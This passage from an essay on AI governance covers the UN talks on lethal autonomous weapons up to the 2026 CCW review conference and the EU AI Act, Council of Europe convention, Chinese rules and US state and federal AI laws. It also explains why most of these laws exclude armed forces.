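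### How writers on AI use the comparison

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the American technology investor Marc Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for stopping nuclear power and fears it will do the same to AI. The principle holds that society should hold back a technology until its makers can show it is safe. The nuclear case supports him to the extent that the benefits lost this way are invisible and can include lives that would have been saved.

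The computer scientist Stuart Russell draws the opposite lesson from the same history in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima cut short the benefits of nuclear power, so a technology's supporters have the most to gain from preventing disasters. The cost studies are consistent with both views. Accidents brought new rules and public opposition, but the American industry was already in trouble before Three Mile Island.

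Some people who worry about advanced AI find the slowdown in nuclear power encouraging. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay by the researcher Katja Grace, lists nuclear energy among technologies that societies have held back despite their economic value. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for the most powerful AI systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's binding inspections mainly check that states do not divert nuclear material to bombs, while its safety standards for reactors are largely advisory. The agency is therefore a better precedent for controlling weapons than for making a civilian product safe.

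All these comparisons have the same weakness. Researchers can estimate how many people nuclear power kills per terawatt-hour, so they can argue about whether a reactor rule was worth its cost. No one has a comparable figure for advanced AI, whose worst possible accident has never happened. Regulators can also inspect a reactor and refuse it a licence, whereas a developer can copy a trained model to another country in hours.

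Fear may not spread to AI the way it spread to nuclear reactors. Most people had heard of the atomic bomb before anyone built a nuclear power station, and both involve radiation, a hazard people cannot see. Most people encountered AI as a search tool or a chatbot before any autonomous weapon became well known, and a chatbot does not expose its users to any of the hazards of a drone. But people doubt whether either technology can be controlled, and a rule on military AI could extend that doubt to civilian systems, as the AEC's bomb-making once affected opinion of its power plants.

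## The talks on autonomous weapons since 2013

Autonomous weapons went from one organisation's report to a UN agenda in a year, before most people had heard of them. By comparison, almost three decades passed between the bombing of Hiroshima and the strict licensing of American reactors.

### From a report to the UN

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty against developing, making or using fully autonomous weapons. It cited predictions that such weapons were 20 to 30 years away. Its argument was mainly legal. A machine would struggle to tell civilians from fighters or to weigh civilian deaths against a military gain, and courts would have nobody to punish for its mistakes. It added that robots would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from shooting.

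The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started in London in April 2013. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, urged states to suspend work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. In November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) accepted a French proposal to discuss them. No massacre or mass protest had pushed the members into it, which fits Carpenter's account of gatekeepers.

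The first meeting took place in May 2014. According to *What happened at the UN killer robot debate*, a news report from that month, Pakistan voiced the greatest concern, Israel talked about how useful military robots could be, and China and Russia took no strong stand. Ron Arkin, an American roboticist who had worked with the Pentagon, said that terminology and definitions were a constant problem.

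Thousands of AI researchers joined the debate in July 2015 by signing an open letter that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also works on catastrophic AI risk, published the letter, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also signed it. The signatories expected the weapons within years and feared an arms race that would make them cheap enough for terrorists and warlords.

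The signatories also worried that AI weapons would provoke a public backlash against AI in general and deprive society of its benefits. They saw a ban partly as a way to protect civilian AI from the fear those weapons would cause.

At the end of 2016 the CCW's members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The UN then cancelled the group's first session, planned for August 2017, because several states had not paid their dues. On the day it should have opened, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies published a letter in which they regretted the cancellation and warned of a "third revolution in warfare". If governments had felt strong public pressure to settle the subject, the session would probably not have been cancelled over unpaid dues.

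### "Slaughterbots" and its critics

The group finally met in November 2017, and campaigners showed delegates a short film called *Slaughterbots*, which the Future of Life Institute had made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the film, a company head shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm. It recognises a face, flies at a dummy and fires a small explosive charge into the dummy's head. Fictional news reports then describe swarms of these drones killing politicians and, later, student activists. Russell says at the end that the film shows the result of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist.

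Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted the American policy on autonomous weapons, replied a month later in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He accepted that most of the technology was real but rejected four assumptions behind the plot: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there was no good defence against them, that governments could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise attacks as large as those in the film. He also doubted that a treaty would stop terrorists from building crude drones at home.

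Russell replied in January 2018, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They argued that cheap, mass-produced weapons such as the AK-47 rifle do reach terrorists, and that nobody had shown a dependable defence against a swarm. They also argued that autonomy removes the need for a large organisation, because one person can launch thousands of drones without pilots. A treaty, in their view, could prevent mass production, which amateurs cannot match.

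The war in Ukraine has since tested parts of this dispute. Russia and Ukraine each build well over a million small attack drones a year, so governments do mass-produce them, though mainly for use against soldiers and vehicles. Both armies use the kind of defences Scharre had in mind, hanging nets over roads and jamming radio links, but the drones still cause a large share of the casualties. Human pilots fly most of the drones. Such drones have become as cheap and numerous as the film depicted, but no group is known to have carried out anything like its massacres.

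### The charge of scare tactics

Critics had accused the campaign of frightening people long before the film. In 2013 Gregory McNeal, an American law professor, wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" to simplify complex legal and technical questions. Carpenter tested part of the charge that year with two versions of her poll, as she describes on Duck of Minerva. Half of her 1,000 respondents read about "killer robots" and half about "autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference to their feelings about the weapons. Their support for a ban also didn't depend on whether she used the campaign's real name or called it a campaign against fully autonomous weapons.

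With 500 people in each half, the poll could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points. But her later experiment also found no significant effect, so the label is unlikely to have created the opposition. The charge fits *Slaughterbots* better, because the film invents victims and shows them dying. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how it affects viewers, but the earlier finding that a story about one imagined victim raises concern about AI suggests that the film would alarm them.

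Any alarm the film caused cannot explain why the subject reached the UN, because the talks began more than three years before its release. Delegates have also shown little sign of acting out of fear. They spent the nine years after the film arguing over legal terms, and in September 2026 they cut a reference to ethical considerations from their main text. The campaign used vivid images to get media coverage and legal arguments to persuade diplomats, who have mostly debated the legal arguments.

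### What the expert group agreed

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many states hoped the review conference of December 2021 would begin treaty negotiations. Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reports that members agreed only to keep talking. In a joint statement published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2021), 16 states, including Brazil, Germany and South Africa, said the expert group's failure had "disappointed us deeply".

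Two years later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026 (Global Issues, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The CCW's members instead gave the expert group three years to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

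The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The report contains the agreed definition, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this a "monumental result", according to a United Nations transcript.

Reaching a final version meant narrowing the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention the design and development of weapons, or whether their behaviour is predictable, reliable and explainable. It covers only the laws of war, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. Austria complained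 that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

The final report omits the 2025 draft's limit on weapons that change their own mission parameters, which France listed among the missing subjects. Italy noted that the agreed wording allows people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". A government could therefore argue that a commander who sets the parameters hours before an attack is still in control.

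### Why the majority cannot get a treaty

The CCW's consensus rule lets any member block a negotiation, and the states with the most to lose from a treaty on autonomous weapons are among those that object to one. The convention's last new protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003. Stop Killer Robots says the 2025 annual meeting shrank to half an hour of administrative decisions, and blames deliberate attempts to undermine the convention.

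*The United States* says that existing law is sufficient, and has pointed to the weapons' benefits, such as greater precision. In September 2026 its delegate asked for the talks to continue for several more years, with more sessions, subgroups of legal and technical experts, and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law. More expertise would probably improve a treaty but would also delay it.

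Russia sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions and believes that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. It calls the CCW the best forum and says discussing the issue elsewhere is counterproductive. Russia gives up nothing by preferring the CCW, because the Geneva talks require consensus and it can block any agreement there.

China has at times supported a ban but defined the weapons to be banned very narrowly. A paper it submitted in 2018 listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it learns to do things its makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. In September 2026 China said it hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate, reached by consensus, but did not say whether the result should be binding.

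India objects partly to public fear of autonomous weapons. Its ambassador told the September meeting that "Stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided" and that states face different security realities. Stigma was one of the main tools of the landmine campaign. India wants the expert group to keep deliberating and to compare how states apply the principles at home.

Both sides of the argument have used definitions to their advantage. British doctrine long defined "autonomous" machines as those that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which excluded every machine in existence. A government can support a ban without giving up any weapons if the ban covers none that exist. The expert group adopted a broader definition in September that makes this harder, which may be the group's most useful achievement.

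A majority of states could negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did. Rosert and Sauer advised against this in 2021. Many more states favour binding rules now, but several of them want the major military powers to take part. South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate, cautioned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea warned that competing forums would fragment the rules. Panama, however, questioned the value of repeating ten years of discussions and proposed that a group without a negotiating mandate should meet for at most five days.

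### The war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made the subject more urgent and a treaty harder to get. Jamming gives both armies a reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear arms. His own forces continued to develop AI weapons, since a country under attack gains little by stopping alone.

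Observers disagree about whether autonomous weapons are in use. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) notes in its summary of an August news report that the two organisations had not confirmed any use on the battlefield. Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch wrote of growing reports that armies were deploying such weapons. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since the ICRC's broad definition includes air defences that armies have used for decades. The rest is about evidence, because the wreckage of a drone seldom shows whether a person chose its last target.

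### The votes of 2026

Since 2023 supporters have also taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a resolution on it every autumn.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
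| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2026 figures come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter of Lex International, which funds work on the subject and has criticised the opponents of negotiations. After the committee adopts a resolution, the full Assembly votes on it. The Assembly passed the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

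Support for the resolutions has barely changed in four years. The most important change was that the United States voted for the first two and against the next two. But the resolutions' requests have grown stronger. In 2025 the committee asked the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations", in the words of Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). On 29 October 2026 it asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

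The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on new weapons, had proposed a mandate to negotiate a draft protocol, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the talks to finish in 2027. Delegates argued through the last night and closed the conference in the early hours of 21 November.

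States gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, explained in Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) that some countries had refused the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. The legal news service JURIST reports that states postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting ends. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

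The size of the majority depends on what counts as support. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules in September, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 members. Midway through the November conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST described the 98 more cautiously, as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. The number is the campaign's own count, and the conference did not vote on it.

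About 65 of the 163 states that voted for the resolution in New York are not on the list of 98 that support binding rules. The figure is rough, because the General Assembly has 193 members and some of the 98 may not have voted in favour. Still, a government can take credit for opposing killer robots by voting for "an instrument" whose legal force remains open. Edelman's theory of symbolic action predicts votes of this kind. Most of the 98 may sincerely support binding rules, but few have large autonomous weapons programmes to give up.

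The talks have taken little time from work on other AI risks. The expert group met formally for 30 days over three years and also held informal consultations, and the participants were mainly disarmament diplomats and military lawyers. Thirteen years of talks without a treaty therefore took time mostly from other disarmament work.

### Commitments without a treaty

Governments have also adopted several softer commitments. The oldest, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, predates the Geneva talks. It came out two days after *Losing Humanity*, though officials had begun drafting it earlier. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review most new ones before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The reviews check whether testing and design allow commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment. The directive exempts some systems, such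 as supervised defences against incoming missiles, and lets the deputy secretary of defence waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A January 2023 revision kept this structure.

The following month the United States proposed a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. States that endorse it promise measures such as legal reviews, training, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but Russia and China had not. The declaration covers military AI as a whole, including software that suggests targets, which the Geneva definition leaves out. It creates no legal duty and has no inspectors. The first draft included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the final version, published that November, dropped that promise.

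The American proposal came during the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea hosted in The Hague. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action there. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, a similar number accepted a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Support from the strongest military powers has fallen as the texts have become more specific, which is evidence against the view that these promises are a stage on the way to binding rules.

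The summits suggest that concern about autonomous weapons led to some discussion of other military uses of AI. For nearly ten years, the UN's discussion of military AI had been almost entirely about autonomous weapons. From 2023, governments also began to discuss logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. The rise of generative AI after ChatGPT may explain this change just as well as the campaign against autonomous weapons does, since generative AI alerted armed forces to many new uses at once.

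The clearest agreement between rivals concerned nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Neither side offered a way to verify compliance, and the commitment required little of them, since neither government had announced a plan to let a machine order a launch.

A year later the General Assembly's First Committee considered a broader resolution. The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), calls for human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications, including any part that uses AI. This would cover early-warning software and the links that carry orders, which armed forces have practical reasons to automate. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*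 gives the committee's vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against the resolution, though in Lima it had accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

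## What AI laws cover and what they leave out

While diplomats in Geneva argued over whether to use the word "negotiate", legislatures passed binding rules on hiring software, deepfakes, chatbots and the most capable AI models. Almost none of these rules apply to armed forces, because some of the laws exempt them outright and others come from legislatures with no power over defence.

### The European Union's AI Act

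The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the broadest AI law so far, sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices in the highest risk category, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and building face recognition databases from images scraped off the internet. Police also may not use live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. Eight of the nine bans have applied since February 2025.

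The Act allows, under certain conditions, "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Suppliers must assess the risks, check their data for bias, keep records, and design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it. The oversight requirement resembles the demand for meaningful human control over weapons, but this is weak evidence that public dread of weapons influenced the Act. European data protection law already limited decisions made solely by computer in 1995, long before campaigns against killer robots began.

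The Act also covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations, which were under way when ChatGPT came out. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test for "systemic" risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act's examples of these risks include help with making chemical or biological weapons and loss of human control. The duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The EU therefore has a binding rule on catastrophic AI risk but none on the use of autonomous weapons.

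In July 2026 European Union legislators postponed much of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The first of those standards appeared only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment delayed the rules without fixing what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

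The same amendment added the ninth ban, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. It covers apps built for the purpose, and also general image generators whose makers could foresee such use and took no reasonable precautions. It has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban was not in the Commission's draft of November 2025. Around the New Year, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of real women and children, and public outcry reached legislators while they could still change the draft. This resembles Birkland's account of focusing events, because the harm was sudden, the victims were identifiable and a bill was already under consideration.

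One law gave women and children a new protection within months but made job applicants wait another 16 months for theirs. The difference is partly technical, because banning "nudification" apps requires fewer standards than testing recruitment software for bias. Also, hardly anyone would publicly defend those apps, while thousands of companies sell or use hiring software.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 2*, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exempts autonomous drones and software that suggests targets, if only armies use them. The Act still covers a system if its maker also sells it to the police or to hospitals.

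Other EU law narrows the exclusion slightly. Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, explains that under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a government must follow EU rules when it imposes duties on private companies in a field EU law covers, even if its aim is national security. An article on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, adds that data protection law still applies to many of the excluded systems because they process Europeans' personal data. These limits matter for surveillance but would hardly affect a drone that recognises tanks by their heat.

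### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). The duties apply fully to public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, a state may apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch government's treaty record (overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

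Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, a state need not apply the rules to activities that protect national security, provided these respect international law and democratic institutions. The defence exclusion has no such condition and reads, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls even the national security clause a "blanket exemption". Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law quoted by SecurityWeek, questioned whether the convention's obligations could be enforced effectively because they were so broad and "fraught with caveats".

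The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it. Leaving out the most contested subject evidently did not speed up ratification. The landmine treaty required armies to destroy weapons they owned, yet it entered into force 15 months after its signing, with 40 ratifications.

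### China's rules

China regulates AI service by service. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, on deepfakes in January 2023 and on generative AI in August 2023. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must keep it from producing material that the state considers subversive. If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also register its algorithm and pass a security assessment. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, partly to protect children and people at risk of suicide.

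Most of these rules control information, which the Communist Party wants to do whether or not the public is afraid. The generative AI rules cover only services offered to the public in China, which leaves out the army's own systems. China's Data Security Law likewise leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Campaigners and opinion polls influence legislation far less in China than in the EU, yet both exclude the military, so public feeling is unlikely to be the reason.

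### American states and the federal government

Congress has passed few binding rules on AI, so most have come from the states. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 131 state laws passed in 2024 that mention AI, up from 49 in 2023. The index finds laws by keyword, and its total does not show which risks they address.

Deepfakes produced the widest agreement. Nearly every state restricts them in some form. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025, which passed the House 409 to 2, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. More than 20 states also restrict deepfakes of election candidates, but these laws conflict with free speech, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down one of California's.

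Laws on *chatbots* followed. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. California has had similar requirements since January 2026, with extra protection for minors and a right to sue. Parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots lobbied legislators directly for such laws.

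Regulation of AI in hiring has progressed less smoothly. New York City has required yearly bias audits of recruitment software since 2023. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in discriminatory ways and required them to tell workers when they use it. Colorado passed a broader law on AI discrimination in 2024 but postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

Two state laws address catastrophic AI risk. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year. These large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as those in which a model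 helps with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

Neither law would stop a company from building a dangerous model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the state sue over serious harm. Much of the industry fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic, one of the companies it covers, had endorsed. SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Pentagon lawfully used a California company's model in a weapon, SB 53 would not cover the resulting danger.

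Federal politicians have tried to override these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace them. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself. It told the advisers to leave state child safety laws alone, so even opponents of state regulation thought those laws were worth keeping.

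Congress has full power over the Pentagon, but until 2026 it did little about autonomous weapons beyond requiring the Pentagon to give notice of changes to its own directive. More ambitious bills followed that year's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Why the laws leave out armed forces

The EU has limited authority over defence, and its treaties leave national security to each member state. It passed the AI Act mainly under its power to keep trade flowing between members, since 27 different sets of AI rules would have split the market. Autonomous weapons aren't sold on that market as ordinary goods. The Act's drafters cited the limit on EU authority in Recital 24, an explanatory paragraph, and added that public international law was the "more appropriate" framework for military AI.

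The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence. *COM(2025)265* (2025), the European Commission's proposal to conclude the treaty, traces this exclusion to the Council's founding Statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of the Council's work in nearly the same words. American states also lack authority over national defence, because the federal constitution gives control of the armed forces to Congress and the president.

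Secrecy is a more practical obstacle to including military systems in AI laws. These laws largely rely on disclosure, requiring suppliers to document their systems, register them and report incidents. An army that published how its drones recognise targets would help the enemy hide from them. But secrecy cannot justify excluding military systems completely. The AI Act lets the police register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and lawmakers could have designed something similar for defence ministries.

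Lobbying seems to have widened the exclusion but not created it. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, left out AI made or used only for military purposes. The member states then added defence and national security. The journalists' network Investigate Europe reported in 2025, from records of closed meetings, that France had pressed hard for this. The addition mostly benefits intelligence services and their suppliers, since the first draft would already have exempted armies.

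The AI Act's exclusion of military AI would most likely have looked the same if nobody had ever campaigned against autonomous weapons. European data protection law, which few people associate with killer robots, excludes national security too. The Act's exclusion also covers all military AI, including logistics and target suggestion, which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons hardly touch. If public fear did play a part, it more plausibly did so indirectly, since people who dread killer robots want more rules for them. Fear helped bring about the separate talks in Geneva, and those talks gave legislators elsewhere a respectable reason to leave the subject alone. The drafters' appeal to international law fits this.

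The EU did restrict autonomous weapons where it had authority, in its own funding. Since 2021 it has paid for joint weapons research through the European Defence Fund. With an exception for defensive systems, the Fund cannot finance lethal autonomous weapons that would strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of target. The European Parliament, which had called for an international ban in 2018, pressed for this condition. The rule is binding but narrow, since member states can still build such weapons with their own money. It is the best evidence in the European record that the campaign against these weapons had influence.

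### Counting laws by risk

The largest collection of AI rules is AGORA, an archive maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses 684 US federal documents from AGORA, dating from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document on 24 kinds of risk. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned it briefly and 3 if it described specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The table shows nine of the 24 risks.

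| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Share of the mentions that describe measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak points in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Leaks of private information | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 39% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19% | 38% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
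| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |

Weapons are in the middle of the list, in a category that also includes cyberattacks and biological agents, so the number for autonomous weapons alone must be lower. Documents that raise the category are more specific about it than usual. Only two of the 24 risks, toxic content and lack of transparency, have a higher share in the last column. This is weak evidence against the idea that weapons attract only symbolic language.

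The figure is less certain because the paper's appendix mistakenly swaps the descriptions of the weapons and fraud categories. If the counts are also swapped, weapons appear in 160 documents, or 23 per cent, and fraud in 112.

National security appears in 415 of the documents, more than any other sector. Even if all 112 documents on weapons and cyberattacks were among them, at most 27 per cent of the 415 would discuss that risk (39 per cent with the higher count). Federal documents thus seem to treat the armed forces mainly as a user of AI and much less often as a source of danger.

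Hung and colleagues also compared attention with expert opinion. The 272 specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 to 5. For every pair of sector and risk, the researchers calculated:

divergence = (vulnerability − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector

Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20 per cent of the documents on fraud mention finance. The top rating of 5 counts as 1, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. Finance had the largest gap overall. A high score means only that a sector gets little attention relative to its rating. The method makes most scores positive, because experts rated most sectors fairly vulnerable and a sector is very unlikely to appear in every document. Ordinary banking law, which AGORA leaves out, may cover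 much of the risk.

These numbers can't show whether attention to weapons crowds out anything else, because that would require following the documents over time. They also mix proposals with laws in force, omit state laws and classified documents, and count a major executive order the same as a minor clause. Counting this way can hide a lot of detail. For example, AGORA's entry for the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists 32 governance strategies in that one document.

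The coding should be treated with caution because the team chose its model after testing five against six human reviewers on just six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The project covered more than 950 documents and found the fewest mentions of AI welfare, interactions between AI agents, and the devaluation of human work. "Governance failure" was among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model applied the category incorrectly. An update in April 2026 raised the total to over 1,000 documents, mostly American, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI governance landscape* (2026) describes the patterns as indicative.

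Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored a smaller set of documents by hand against a stricter standard. He rated 21 laws and frameworks on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and economic and social risks scored close to zero. One person's scores are easy to dispute, but the low scores for economic harm are consistent with the count of federal documents.

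### Eight risks compared

The table below compares public concern with the rules in the EU and the United States. Where possible, the measure of concern is the German public's risk score, on a scale from −100 to 100, from the survey by Brauner and colleagues.

| Risk | Public concern | Binding rules by late 2026 | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal misuse of AI | 68 | Ordinary criminal law, few rules specific to AI | Offenders |
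| Surveillance | 67 | EU bans on several practices | Police and companies in the EU, but not intelligence services |
| Autonomous weapons | 66 (for AI in warfare) | No treaty; a condition on EU research money | Recipients of that money |
| Discrimination in hiring | 58 | Illinois and New York City; EU rules due in December 2027 | Employers, later also software suppliers |
| Catastrophic AI risk | 57 (for loss of human control) | EU and California; New York from January 2027 | A handful of large developers |
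| Job loss | 49; first among themes that moved Americans | Almost none | Almost nobody |
| Harm to children from chatbots | No score; children came second among those themes | California and New York | Chatbot companies |
| Sexual deepfakes | No score | EU ban, US federal law, most US states | App makers, platforms, users |

Public dread is a poor match for what AI laws cover. The three highest dread scores are within two points of each other, yet the law treats the three risks very differently. Job loss matters a great deal to Americans, but almost no rules address it. The German scores are a rough guide to American feeling, but American polls show an even larger mismatch over jobs.

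AI harms are more likely to be regulated when their victims are visible. People harmed by deepfakes, chatbots and AI hiring tools can describe what happened to them, and there are rules for all three. But workers who lose their jobs to AI are visible too, and the law offers them little that is specific to AI. Catastrophic risk has rules even though it has no victims yet.

*Organised interests* help explain these exceptions. Limits on automation would cost employers money across the whole economy, whereas few companies depend on nudification apps. Developers defeated the strict Californian bill on catastrophic risk and accepted the lighter one. Defence ministries also have strong reasons to resist rules on weapons. But this explanation is too flexible, because an observer who knows which rules passed can usually find a lobby that wanted them or failed to stop them.

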